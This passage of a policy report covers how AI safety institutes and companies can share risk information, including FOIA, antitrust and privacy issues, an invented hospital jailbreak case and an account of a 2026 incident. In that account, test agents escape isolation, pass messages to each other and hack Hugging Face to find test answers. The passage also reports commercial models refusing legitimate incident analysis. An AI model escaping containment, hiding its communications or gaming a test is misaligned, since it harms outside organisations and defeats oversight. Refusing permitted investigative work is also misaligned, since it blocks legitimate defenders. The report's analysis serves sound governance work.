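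The main argument for sharing is that it spares institutes from duplicating work and companies from facing ten different sets of expectations. The main objection is that companies may stop cooperating if an institute leaks their secrets. Thurnherr also mentions the less obvious risk that institutes may all miss the same problem if they all adopt the same methods.

The ratings are Thurnherr's own judgements, so testing them on realistic cases is useful. Suppose the British institute finds a jailbreak that makes several companies' models write code for attacking the hospital program. Model vulnerabilities aren't among the listed categories, but a working prompt would help attackers if it leaked, so the institute should keep it from the network. It could still send the prompt to the American center, which works with most of the affected companies. But it seems wrong to withhold the news that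 the jailbreak exists, because Japanese hospitals may use the same program, and Japan's institute could warn them with a description that leaves out the prompt. The institute should therefore apply the two questions to each part of a finding separately. Thurnherr also expects future versions to divide the categories more finely.

Suppose the American center discovers, three weeks before a model's release, that the model finds flaws in medical software better than most experts. Under the proposal, the center would withhold this result until release and then decide case by case whether to share it. But the other members could use those three weeks to get hospitals to install updates. The reasons for secrecy apply mostly to the company's name, the score and the test method, so with the company's agreement, the center could tell members that attacks on medical software are likely to become easier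 within weeks. It should be more careful with a biological result, because a malicious group might learn from even a short summary which approach is worth trying.

The proposal has two gaps. It doesn't address whether the information identifies anyone, which matters far more for misuse reports than for test scores. It also attributes companies' reluctance to share mainly to fear of losing secrets to competitors, but because the EU belongs to the network, a weakness that a company disclosed in confidence to a British tester could also reach the company's European regulator. Before sharing anything with all ten members, an institute should check whether it identifies anyone and whether it could reach a regulator.

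### Keeping control of onward sharing

Intelligence agencies have long dealt with this problem through originator control, under which a recipient must ask the original sender before passing information on. American agencies mark documents covered by this rule ORCON. The sender can rarely sue a foreign government that breaks the rule, but it can stop sending information, which is usually a more serious threat than a lawsuit.

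The EDPB similarly expects agreements between public bodies to normally ban onward sharing of personal data, even with another agency in the same country. If they allow it, the first recipient should generally get the sender's express permission, and the new recipient must accept the same safeguards. The request should explain which data the recipient wants to share and why, and name any other country involved. An agreement can make exceptions, for instance to save a life or where the recipient's own law requires disclosure, but the recipient should then notify the sender, beforehand if possible.

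A court can override originator control, the sender's veto over further disclosure. In 2010, the English Court of Appeal ordered the British government to publish seven paragraphs based on American intelligence about the mistreatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The government had argued that publication would damage intelligence sharing. The case shows why the veto shouldn't be absolute, since a government can use it to hide its own wrongdoing. An AI company could likewise use a veto to hide an embarrassing failure from people at risk.

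Requiring the sender's approval before information is forwarded also causes delay, particularly over a weekend. The sender can avoid this by attaching a shorter version, without the prompts or personal data, that recipients may forward at once. The agreement can also list agencies that the sender has approved in advance and name someone who can answer requests at night.

Companies need the same protection when they give information to their own government. A testing agreement should specify which foreign institutes may see the results and whether the company must approve each one. It should also require the institute to keep a list of recipients, so that corrections and deletions can reach all of them.

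### Partners outside the network

Many countries with AI companies or vulnerable hospitals don't belong to the network. India has an AI safety institute, and China has several strong developers, some of which publish their models' weights for anyone to download. In 2025, Chinese institutions set up the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes.

There are good reasons to share some information with China. Criminals can use a model from China or the United States to attack a hospital in the other country. If a jailbreak works on a widely used Chinese model, the model's developer is best placed to fix it in the next version. Thurnherr's first category would be a sensible starting point, because agreeing on what counts as an AI incident reveals no secrets and would make an emergency call easier to understand.

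Chinese disclosure rules make it riskier to send technical details to companies in China. Since September 2021, companies that make network products there have had to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days. A foreign company that privately warns a Chinese software maker about a flaw should therefore expect the Chinese government to learn of it soon, even if the maker has promised confidentiality. The sender could reduce the risk by preparing a fix first, or by warning affected users elsewhere at the same time.

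The same rules also make it hard to get information back, because they forbid people in China to share unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. China also has a rule like Article 48 that bars companies from giving personal data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval. The Irish subsidiary has no adequacy decision for China, and it could hardly promise that Chinese authorities would use a suspect's e-mail address only to protect hospitals. Account details should therefore stay out of any exchange with China.

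## Disclosure, enforcement, liability and antitrust risks for the sharer

A notice without personal data can still harm the company that sends it. Suppose the company in the hospital case writes to a government AI body about its near miss, in which its software flagged the accounts three weeks early but an employee dismissed the alert. A journalist could ask the agency for the letter, a regulator could open a case, and a hospital's lawyers could quote the letter in court. If the company also tells its rivals, someone could accuse them all of collusion.

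### Could the letter be published?

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, but Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The main ruling on what "confidential" means is *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much individual shops received through the food stamp programme. The Supreme Court rejected the older requirement to show that publication would cause substantial competitive harm. It held that information is confidential at least when the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

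The Court didn't decide whether information qualifies without that assurance, so the company should get one in writing before it sends the letter. Even then, there are several gaps:

- The information has to be commercial. A test method clearly is, but an account of an employee's mistake is less obviously so.
- Since 2016, an agency has also had to foresee some harm from releasing a record, and courts disagree about what kind of harm counts under Exemption 4.
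- The exemption doesn't apply to Congress, and a committee that obtains the letter can publish it.

A 1987 executive order requires agencies to notify a company before releasing information the company has marked as confidential. The company can then object or sue to stop the release.

Two statutes give some reports firmer protection. The 2015 Act exempts cyber threat indicators from these requests. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 covers information about the security of critical infrastructure that a company volunteers to the Department of Homeland Security with a written statement claiming the protection. The 2002 Act would suit a report about the hospital program, but not one about a biology test.

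Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Section 41 exempts information that someone supplied in confidence, if they could sue for breach of confidence over its publication. Section 43 covers trade secrets and commercial harm, and section 24 covers national security. Under sections 43 and 24, the department must also weigh the public interest in publication. Section 41 has no separate public interest test, but courts don't enforce a confidence when the public interest in disclosure is strong enough, so the department has to consider much the same question. It can promise to consult a company before answering a request for its information, but it can't contract out of the Act.

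In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. It protects trade secrets, source code, investigations and security interests. It probably covers a voluntary letter to the AI Office, because its wording isn't limited to information an authority has demanded. But the authorities may issue warnings and exchange information with each other. People can also request the Commission's documents under a separate EU regulation. The Commission can refuse on commercial grounds unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

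California's SB 53 gives the most direct protection from public disclosure. It exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law, along with developers' summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. It also encourages, but doesn't require, developers to report incidents involving less advanced models, so the exemption should cover some voluntary reports. The near miss in the hospital case doesn't meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so a letter about it would have to rely on more general exemptions. The state may still pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

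### Regulators and lawsuits

Investigators can still obtain the letter even if it is withheld from journalists. *The FTC Has Launched a Major Investigation Into Top AI Firms* (Bolt, 2026) reported on September 30 that the commission had begun an inquiry into the leading AI companies. A company that reports an incident has good reason to ask whether its report could become evidence, particularly if it reports to the task force that the FTC's chairman helps to lead.

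It could get three kinds of reassurance, which differ greatly in strength:

| | Statutory bar | Contract clause | Agency's promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Every agency, court or litigant the statute covers | The parties, though an official can't sign away another agency's powers | At most, the agency that made it |
| Effect on a private lawsuit | Can keep the report out of the case | None, if a court orders a party to hand the report over | None |
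| If someone breaks it | A court can exclude the report or dismiss the claim | The sender can sue or leave the channel | Usually nothing in the United States, though British and EU courts sometimes enforce a clear promise |
| How it ends | The legislature repeals it or lets it expire | As the contract provides | The agency changes its policy |
| Example | The 2002 Act on critical infrastructure | The Frontier Model Forum's limits on use | The FAA's waiver of penalties for pilots |

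Under the 2002 Act, if a company submits information in good faith, neither an agency nor anyone else may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. The bar doesn't apply to criminal prosecutions, or to the same facts if a litigant gets them another way. A hospital that sued over the dismissed alert could therefore demand the company's monitoring logs, but couldn't quote the letter to Homeland Security. A letter to CAISI, which is part of the Department of Commerce, would not have this protection.

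Unless a statute protects it, an American court can order the company to produce any relevant letter that isn't privileged, and the other side can demand copies from everyone who received it. Courts have been inconsistent even about aviation safety reports. In 1997 a federal court in Florida gave limited protection to an airline's pilot reports in litigation over a crash near Cali, Colombia. In 2008 a federal court in Kentucky refused to protect similar reports after a crash at Lexington.

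Legal privilege is unreliable protection for shared information, because a company that shows its lawyers' advice to outsiders usually loses the privilege. A letter sharing risk information should state what happened and leave out any opinion about who was legally at fault.

### Could these protections hide wrongdoing?

Each of these protections also keeps information from people who may have a right to it. If the attackers had used those three weeks to shut down a ward, its patients would want to know about the dismissed alert, and a rule that kept it secret would put the company's interests above theirs. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a newspaper revealed what OpenAI's staff had known about the attacker. If a law kept everything companies sent through a sharing channel secret, another company could use the channel to hide such facts.

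Something similar has happened in healthcare. A 2005 federal law encourages hospitals to report errors to patient safety organisations and keeps those reports out of most lawsuits. A hospital in Jacksonville, Florida, argued that the law protected incident records it had to keep under state law. The family of a patient with severe neurological injuries wanted the records for a negligence case. Florida's Supreme Court ruled for the family in 2017, after years of litigation.

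Laws on sharing AI risk information should protect the report but not the facts in it. Logs, e-mails and witnesses should stay available to courts, and a company shouldn't be able to make an existing document secret by attaching it to a report. A law can also protect a company from lawsuits over sharing information but not from lawsuits over the harm itself, as the 2015 Act does.

To limit deliberate abuse, the protection should also exclude crimes, falsified reports and anything a law already requires the company to report. It should still allow whistleblowing. Article 78 does this with an exception for cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the general public interest.

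Publishing totals helps the public judge the system without seeing individual reports. From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. With so few large developers, even combined figures may identify one company, but that risk seems acceptable for the sake of some public oversight. Totals don't help a particular victim, though, so confidentiality is much easier to justify for a near miss than for an incident in which someone was hurt.

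### Sharing warnings or agreeing to slow down

Antitrust law treats an exchange of safety information differently from an agreement between competitors to develop or release products more slowly. American courts usually weigh the benefits of an information exchange against its harm to competition, but they may condemn an agreement to limit output without considering the reasons for it.

A European case shows where the line between lawful and unlawful cooperation among competitors can fall. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The carmakers had held technical meetings for years, and the Commission said that parts of their cooperation, such as standardising the filler neck for the cleaning fluid, raised no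 concerns.

The same distinction applies in the hospital case:

| | Exchanging information | Agreeing to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Telling a rival which jailbreak the attackers used | Agreeing that neither company will release a better coding model until hospitals have repaired the program |
| Main antitrust risk | Commercial secrets slip into the exchange | The agreement itself restricts competition |
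| What the company can do alone | Publish the technique | Delay its own model |

An agreement between companies to delay AI models might well protect patients, but safety is a weak defence in American antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. Informal government approval doesn't help much either. In 1940 the Court ruled that such approval didn't excuse oil companies from a price-fixing charge, so signing an accord at the White House doesn't protect companies from a private antitrust suit.

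### The September 2026 lawsuit

Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them in a federal court in California on September 18, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They argue that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

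According to the complaint, most of the coordination took place in public on September 12. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of the other three companies responded in agreement that day. The complaint also cites a July statement, signed by senior employees of several companies, about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

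The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and a favourable reply to an essay isn't necessarily one. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. But Sam Altman's reply may help the plaintiffs, because he wrote that OpenAI didn't think it needed "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin the work.

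The plaintiffs don't object to companies warning each other about attackers, but the suit could still affect a sharing channel. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can ask for the companies' messages to each other. A remark about release dates in a thread about jailbreaks could then be used against the companies.

### The case for a new law

Schnabel and Crane, writing in August 2026, argue that uncertainty stops companies from cooperating even where the law would probably allow it. In-house lawyers can't simply authorise a researcher to call a counterpart at another company, because whether the call is legal depends on the facts of each conversation. Companies can ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion, but getting one often takes months.

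The agencies have also withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained that they did not replace them. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) explain that, under those guidelines, the agencies presumed many collaborations lawful if the participants together held no more than 20% of the market. That presumption would help a group of small developers, but the Frontier Model Forum's members almost certainly hold a far larger share.

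The best evidence that antitrust fears matter is testimony from the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, which Schnabel and Crane quote. He said members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The cooperation against model copying that Bloomberg Law reported in April therefore seems to have stopped at detection. But the testimony doesn't establish how much more members would share under a new law, because they would benefit from legal protection and may have other reasons not to help their rivals.

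Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on July 23, and two members of the House sponsored it there. It would let companies exchange information or help each other with six kinds of AI security risk:

1. theft, copying or military use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that seriously threatens national security;
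2. substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
3. serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
4. a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system;
5. AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the risks above;
6. weaknesses that let intruders create one of these risks or gain access for one of those four countries.

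The attack on the hospital program would probably qualify, but the support staff's observation about users' delusions wouldn't. An American start-up's copying of customer-service answers wouldn't either, unless it created one of the listed risks.

The bill would also allow companies to agree on a delay if they first notified the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the planned restriction. In either case, a company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. A company that received information would need controls to prevent other uses. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop even a good-faith effort if it was likely to increase the overall risk.

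The bill's exemption for exchanging information explicitly excludes price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts, but its exemption for agreements to delay does not. The purpose test should rule out most abuse, but Congress could easily add the same exclusion to the delay exemption.

The 2015 Act already covers AI threats that are also attacks on computer systems. Schiff's office therefore overstates the gap when it claims, in its *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), that sharing information about AI threats has no protection equivalent to that for cyber threats. The bill would matter most for biological risks and loss of control. It would remove only the antitrust risk, so a company could still face a privacy claim or action by a regulator. Its secrecy rules cover the notices about delays but not ordinary warnings.

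Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, quoted by Senator Banks's office (2026), makes a different argument for the bill, which is that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". That seems right whether or not their antitrust fears are sincere.

### The case against an exemption

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several lawful ways to work together on safety. Many antitrust specialists seem to agree. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts consulted opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber didn't publish how many people answered. It asked about slowing or coordinating the release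 of new capabilities, so the answers don't show that these experts would oppose protection that covered only warnings.

Guidance would be quicker than a statute and easier to correct, but Schnabel and Crane object that it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. The September lawsuit supports their point, because subscribers brought it and no agency's assurance could have prevented it. Their organisation, the Law Reform Institute, advised the bill's sponsors, so they have an interest in the outcome, but they are right about whom guidance would bind. They also point out that Congress still thought the 2015 Act necessary after the agencies published reassuring guidance on cyber threats in 2014.

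Officials have objected mainly to the companies' motives. According to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, as a personal opinion, that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry" to protect them from challengers. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration later called the request "moat-digging". Critics of corporate power share the suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the request as a ruse. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

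Antitrust objections are strongest against a joint slowdown in AI development. If the four largest developers agree to wait, each keeps its customers and none has to worry about another getting ahead. A smaller company that joins late may find that its rivals have already set the terms. Telling a competitor about a jailbreak seems much less likely to keep anyone out of the market, especially if small developers receive the same warning.

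Congress could therefore pass the bill's protection for exchanging information and debate coordinated delays separately. Leaving delays unprotected would be an important drawback, because companies sometimes need time to repair a flaw before anyone releases a more capable model. In those cases, the government could order or supervise the delay, so that the companies wouldn't decide for themselves whether it was justified.

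Neither part is law. The Senate bill is S. 5105, according to the bill tracker PRIA. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but Congress was still working on that bill in early December. Companies have to plan based on existing law, and an American exemption wouldn't bind European competition authorities.

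### Terms to ask for

A careful participant can cover some of the remaining gaps by contract. The agreement could include terms such as these, adapted by a lawyer to the country and the recipient:

1. The sender provides the information voluntarily, normally keeps it private, and relies on the recipient's promise of confidentiality.
2. The recipient will tell the sender within two working days if anyone requests the information through a court or under freedom of information law, unless the law forbids it, and will give the sender time to object.
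3. The recipient will use the information only for the listed safety purposes. It will not use it to investigate or penalise the sender, except for a crime or deliberate deception, but may act on facts it learns elsewhere.
4. Only the named offices may see the information. Anyone else needs the sender's permission and must accept the same terms.
5. Sharing is not an admission of fault and does not replace a report that the law requires.
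6. Companies will not discuss prices, costs, customers or release plans. Each will decide alone whether to delay a product, sales staff will not see the exchange, and a lawyer will review the agenda and keep a record of each meeting.
7. Nothing in the agreement stops anyone from reporting a crime, warning people in danger or making a protected whistleblower disclosure.
8. These duties continue if a member leaves or a protective law expires. Recipients will delete the information on an agreed date, unless the law requires them to keep it.
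9. The channel will publish yearly totals of notices, official requests for information and breaches of these terms.
10. A recipient that breaks the terms must tell the sender immediately and help to limit the damage. The sender may suspend sharing and ask a court for an order.

The ban on using information against the sender will be the hardest term to get from a government. A testing office may be able to promise that it won't start a case itself, but it usually can't make that promise for the FTC or a prosecutor. The company should ask who has the authority to sign and which agencies the promise covers.

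If the answer is unsatisfactory, the company can still share the lesson without describing its own mistake. For example, it could advise other developers to require a second person to approve the dismissal of any alert about attacks on hospitals. If an official asks whether the advice comes from a real case, the company may decline to answer, but it mustn't lie, because knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency about something important is a crime.

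## A disclosure worked through from detection to follow-up

An expanded version of the invented hospital case shows how the rules fit together. An American AI company's monitoring software flags 40 accounts whose users have been looking for flaws in the hospital records program. The company manages 37 of the accounts, all for users in the United States, and its Irish subsidiary manages the other three for users in the EU. The company has sharing agreements with CISA, Britain's AI Security Institute and two rival AI companies, Rival A and Rival B.

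### Why most flagged users are innocent

Suppose the company has 1.2 billion users and one in a million is malicious. Its software catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.01% of the others.

- There are 1,200 malicious users (1.2 billion ÷ 1 million), and the software flags 1,080 of them.
- It also flags 0.01% of the other 1,199,998,800 users, which is about 120,000 innocent people.

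Only 1,080 of roughly 121,080 flagged users are malicious, or 0.9%. The software wrongly flags just one in 10,000 innocent users, but innocent users outnumber malicious ones so heavily that false alarms far outnumber correct flags. Catching every malicious user would raise the malicious share of flagged users only to 1.0%, while cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would raise it to about 8%.

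Human review helps much more. Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of the malicious users and wrongly suspects 1% of the innocent ones, and a second check then keeps 90% of the malicious users and 5% of the innocent:

| Stage | Malicious users | Innocent users | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by software | 1,080 | 120,000 | 0.9% |
| Still suspected after one reviewer | 972 | 1,200 | 45% |
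| Still suspected after a second check | 875 | 60 | 94% |

These error rates are invented, and the last row is optimistic because it assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. In practice, a hired security tester may look like an attacker to both reviewers. At ten minutes per account, the first round of review would also take about 20,000 hours, or a year's work for 12 people.

The company should therefore take stronger measures only as it becomes more certain. Refusing a suspicious request delays an innocent user by a few minutes, so a software flag may be enough to justify it. Reporting everyone the software flags would put 120,000 innocent people under suspicion, which would be very hard to defend as necessary or proportionate under European law.

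The 0.9% figure doesn't apply directly to the 40 accounts, because all of them were examining the same hospital program. Attackers are probably much more common among them than among flagged users in general, but students and professional testers probably are too, and someone has to read the conversations to tell them apart.

### From the first alert to the first notice

The company makes these decisions over four days and writes down the reason for each:

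| When | Decision | Reason in the written record |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | Preserve the logs and limit the 40 accounts' access to coding help | Attackers lose time, and innocent users lose little |
| Monday, 10:00 | Tell the program's maker about the flaw | The maker can start a repair without knowing who found it |
| Monday, 11:00 | Have two employees separately read the flagged conversations | The software is wrong too often to rely on alone |
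| Monday, 16:00 | Check for reporting duties | The company knows of no attack or injury, so neither California nor the EU requires a report |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | Suspend six accounts, restore 31 and keep limits on three | The reviewers' findings |
| Tuesday, 14:00 | Send a notice without personal data to all four recipients | Each can act on the technique |
| Thursday, 11:00 | Send identifiers to Rival A | Rival A has seen the same technique and needs to know whether the users are the same |

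The reviewers find innocent explanations for 31 accounts. Nineteen belong to students doing the same course exercise, nine to a security firm's staff and three to hospital IT workers checking their own system. To confirm the firm's role, the company asks the program's maker, without suggesting a name, who has permission to test it. The maker names the same firm.

The reviewers can't classify three accounts, so the company shares nothing about them. The other six users, one of whom is in the EU, have the same unpublished attack script. They have built working code to exploit the flaw and asked how to hide it from a hospital's monitoring software. They are probably attackers, although hired testers sometimes do the same things.

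The company doesn't go to the police yet, because the conversations mention no target or date. The record lists what would change this decision, such as a named hospital, a ransom demand or a sign that someone has already broken in. It also names an employee who will recheck the reporting duties whenever a reply adds a new fact. Developers can submit critical safety incident reports to the state confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

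The record itself contains personal data, so the company restricts access to it and sets a date for deleting the account details, but keeps the reasons longer.

### The version for everyone

The notice's headings broadly follow the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA published in January 2025 through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership with companies and foreign governments. The playbook grew out of two practice exercises in 2024. Its checklists cover what happened, how the company found out, which systems are affected, the technical signs of an attack, and what the company has done about it. It also asks senders to use Traffic Light labels.

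> **Notice 017, version A: no personal data**
>
> - **Activity:** Several users got the sender's model to find a flaw in a hospital records program and write code that exploits it.
> - **Method:** They pasted the program's file-import function in fragments, asked the model to repair each one, and then asked what the repair would prevent.
> - **Signs to look for:** Repeated requests to repair medical import code, followed by questions about avoiding a hospital's monitoring software.
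> - **Confidence:** Moderate. The users may be authorised testers.
> - **Known effects:** None on any hospital.
> - **Action so far:** The sender has suspended accounts, changed its safeguards and told the program's maker about the flaw.
> - **Removed:** Identities, prompts, number of accounts, dates and countries.
> - **Permitted use:** Safety and security only. This notice alone is not grounds for closing an account.
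> - **Reply:** The sender asks recipients to tell its duty desk within two working days whether they have seen this method.

The notice lists a duty desk as the contact instead of a named person, so it contains no personal data about staff either. It omits the number of accounts because that number could help a reader recognise the group.

| Recipient | Version | Label | Deletion date | Likely use |
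|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | A | Amber | Review after 12 months | Warning hospitals |
| UK AI Security Institute | A | Amber+Strict | Review after 12 months | Testing whether other models can be misused in the same way |
| Rival A | A, then B | Amber+Strict for A, Red for B | 12 months for A, 30 days for B | Finding the same technique, then the same users |
| Rival B | A | Amber+Strict | 12 months | Finding the same technique |

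CISA's copy carries the looser Amber label so the agency can pass the warning to hospitals. The two government recipients get a review date instead of a deletion date because public records laws may prevent them from promising to delete anything.

### The version with identifiers

On Wednesday, Rival B replies that it has seen nothing similar. Rival A has found the same script in seven accounts and asks whether they belong to the same people. The company sends it a second version:

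Version B of Notice 017 contains personal data and is for two named investigators at Rival A. It lists five e-mail addresses, hashed with the two companies' shared key, and one server address that all five users connected through. The notice reports a suspicion, not a finding. Rival A may compare the identifiers only with accounts it has already flagged for this method, and a person must review Rival A's own evidence before it acts against anyone. Rival A may not share the notice further. It must delete identifiers that don't match within 24 hours of receiving them and the rest within 30 days, and confirm both deletions in writing. Each company will tell the other about an error within one working day.

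Only Rival A has both a reason to compare accounts and its own evidence to check them against. Rival B has nothing to compare. The British institute can test models, and CISA can warn hospitals, without knowing who the users are.

The company leaves out the sixth suspect, whose account is in the EU. It would find it hard to show under the European rules that sending that suspect's address to an American rival was necessary, because the other five addresses are probably enough to identify the group.

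### When the company has named the wrong person

Rival A matches four of the five addresses to accounts, reviews its own logs and closes all four accounts. On day 12, one of the four users appeals to the first company and shows a hospital's written permission to test the program. The script turns out to be one that professional testers share.

The company restores the account and sends Rival A a correction that afternoon. Rival A rechecks its own evidence, reopens the user's account and confirms this in writing. The company tells the user which company received the address. It asks its reviewers to re-examine the other five suspects, because the script was part of the evidence against them too. On day 30, Rival A confirms that it has deleted the remaining identifiers.

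This correction worked because the user appealed and the company knew exactly who had the address. Many people wouldn't appeal, and some wouldn't connect a ban by one company with a ban by another. The company should therefore tell users that it has shared their identifiers by the time the investigation ends, unless the law or a continuing danger prevents it.

### Who told whom in the Hugging Face incident

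In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to a cybersecurity test. The companies had to improvise their response.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report. The others come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's announcement and updates (2026), and Harvey and Youssef's news report, *'Never bring a knife to a gunfight'*.

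| Date | Who told whom | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| July 6 | OpenAI told JFrog, a software maker | Agents had exploited a flaw in JFrog's Artifactory program |
| July 16 | Hugging Face told the public, having also told law enforcement | AI agents had broken in, but it didn't know whose |
| July 17 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer | Was any OpenAI data affected? |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared findings | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
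| July 21 | OpenAI told the public | Its models had caused the breach |
| July 28 | OpenAI updated the public | It would keep notifying the owners of other services its agents had used |
| By early August | OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the European Commission | Details not public |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to July 16, based on a conference talk by OpenAI.

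OpenAI found the compromise on July 5 and reported the flaw to JFrog the next day, without needing to identify anyone. But agents had been leaving each other messages in Artifactory since May, and an internal team noticed some of this around May 26. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the same behaviour, and they advised that the test didn't need to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't grasped the significance of the messages in early July. Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents reached the internet again the next day. People had noticed the danger, as they had before the Washington collision, but those who could have stopped it didn't act. A company can't use a sharing channel to warn others of a danger that its own staff haven't recognised.

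Hugging Face's announcement described the attackers' methods but didn't list the accounts or servers they had used. The link between the two investigations emerged four days later, on July 20, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asked for them to be replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. It had also found an OpenAI server's name and an outside storage account that OpenAI had found too.

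If Hugging Face already had those details on July 16, it could have sent them privately to the main AI companies, as in version B, and OpenAI could then have searched its own systems immediately. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, since the intrusion there ended on July 13, but agents were still active inside OpenAI and gained further access on July 19. A server name usually isn't personal data, so sharing one often raises fewer legal complications than sharing a user's e-mail address.

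Much less is known about what governments heard. The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI or Hugging Face had notified the White House or federal cybersecurity agencies. The White House was monitoring the incident by July 23 (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). Forlini could not confirm whether or when Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, which declined to comment (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). According to Mission Local, a California official told a hearing that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, so that law didn't require OpenAI to report it.

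OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and Anthropic found that its models had compromised three organisations' systems. This is some of the clearest evidence that sharing works, although the warning was a public statement and didn't need a private channel. Government testers also have incidents to share. Nolan reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own cybersecurity tests.

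The early accounts also contained mistakes and gaps. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the two companies first described materially different attack paths. According to Forlini, Hugging Face later amended its report to clarify that the agents had hacked an unsecured application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, not Modal itself. A company can lose customers if it is described as hacked, so channels need a correction procedure for organisations as well as people.

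### Staffing and replies

OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes when monitoring detects worrying behaviour in its tests. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is sensible for experiments, because an unnecessary pause wastes only computer time. But if reviewers can't resolve their doubts about naming a user, they should share the technique and withhold the user's identity, unless someone's life is in danger.

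Each member of a channel needs someone on duty at all hours, a second reviewer for any notice that names a person, and a lawyer the duty staff can reach. A different employee should handle appeals, because reviewers may be reluctant to admit their mistakes. Members also need tools that work in an emergency. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran a downloadable model on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

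A recipient should acknowledge an urgent notice within an hour and a routine one within a working day. Within 30 days, it should tell the sender whether the notice was useful and what changed as a result. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) cites evidence from healthcare that incident reporting works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. This is probably true of AI incident reporting too.

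### Audits and redress

An auditor should choose cases at random and include some that the company decided not to share. The audits of CISA's automated service showed that sample size matters. If auditors check 34 randomly chosen notices and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 8%, at the 95% confidence level. If they check 300 and find none, the rate is unlikely to exceed 1%. For a small channel, auditors can check every notice that contained identifiers.

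The auditor also has to be free to ask awkward questions. OpenAI let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research study its agents' behaviour, but according to Mission Local, both agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. The study covered June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. These limits may be reasonable for a technical study, but an audit of a sharing channel has to cover what the company knew and when it acted.

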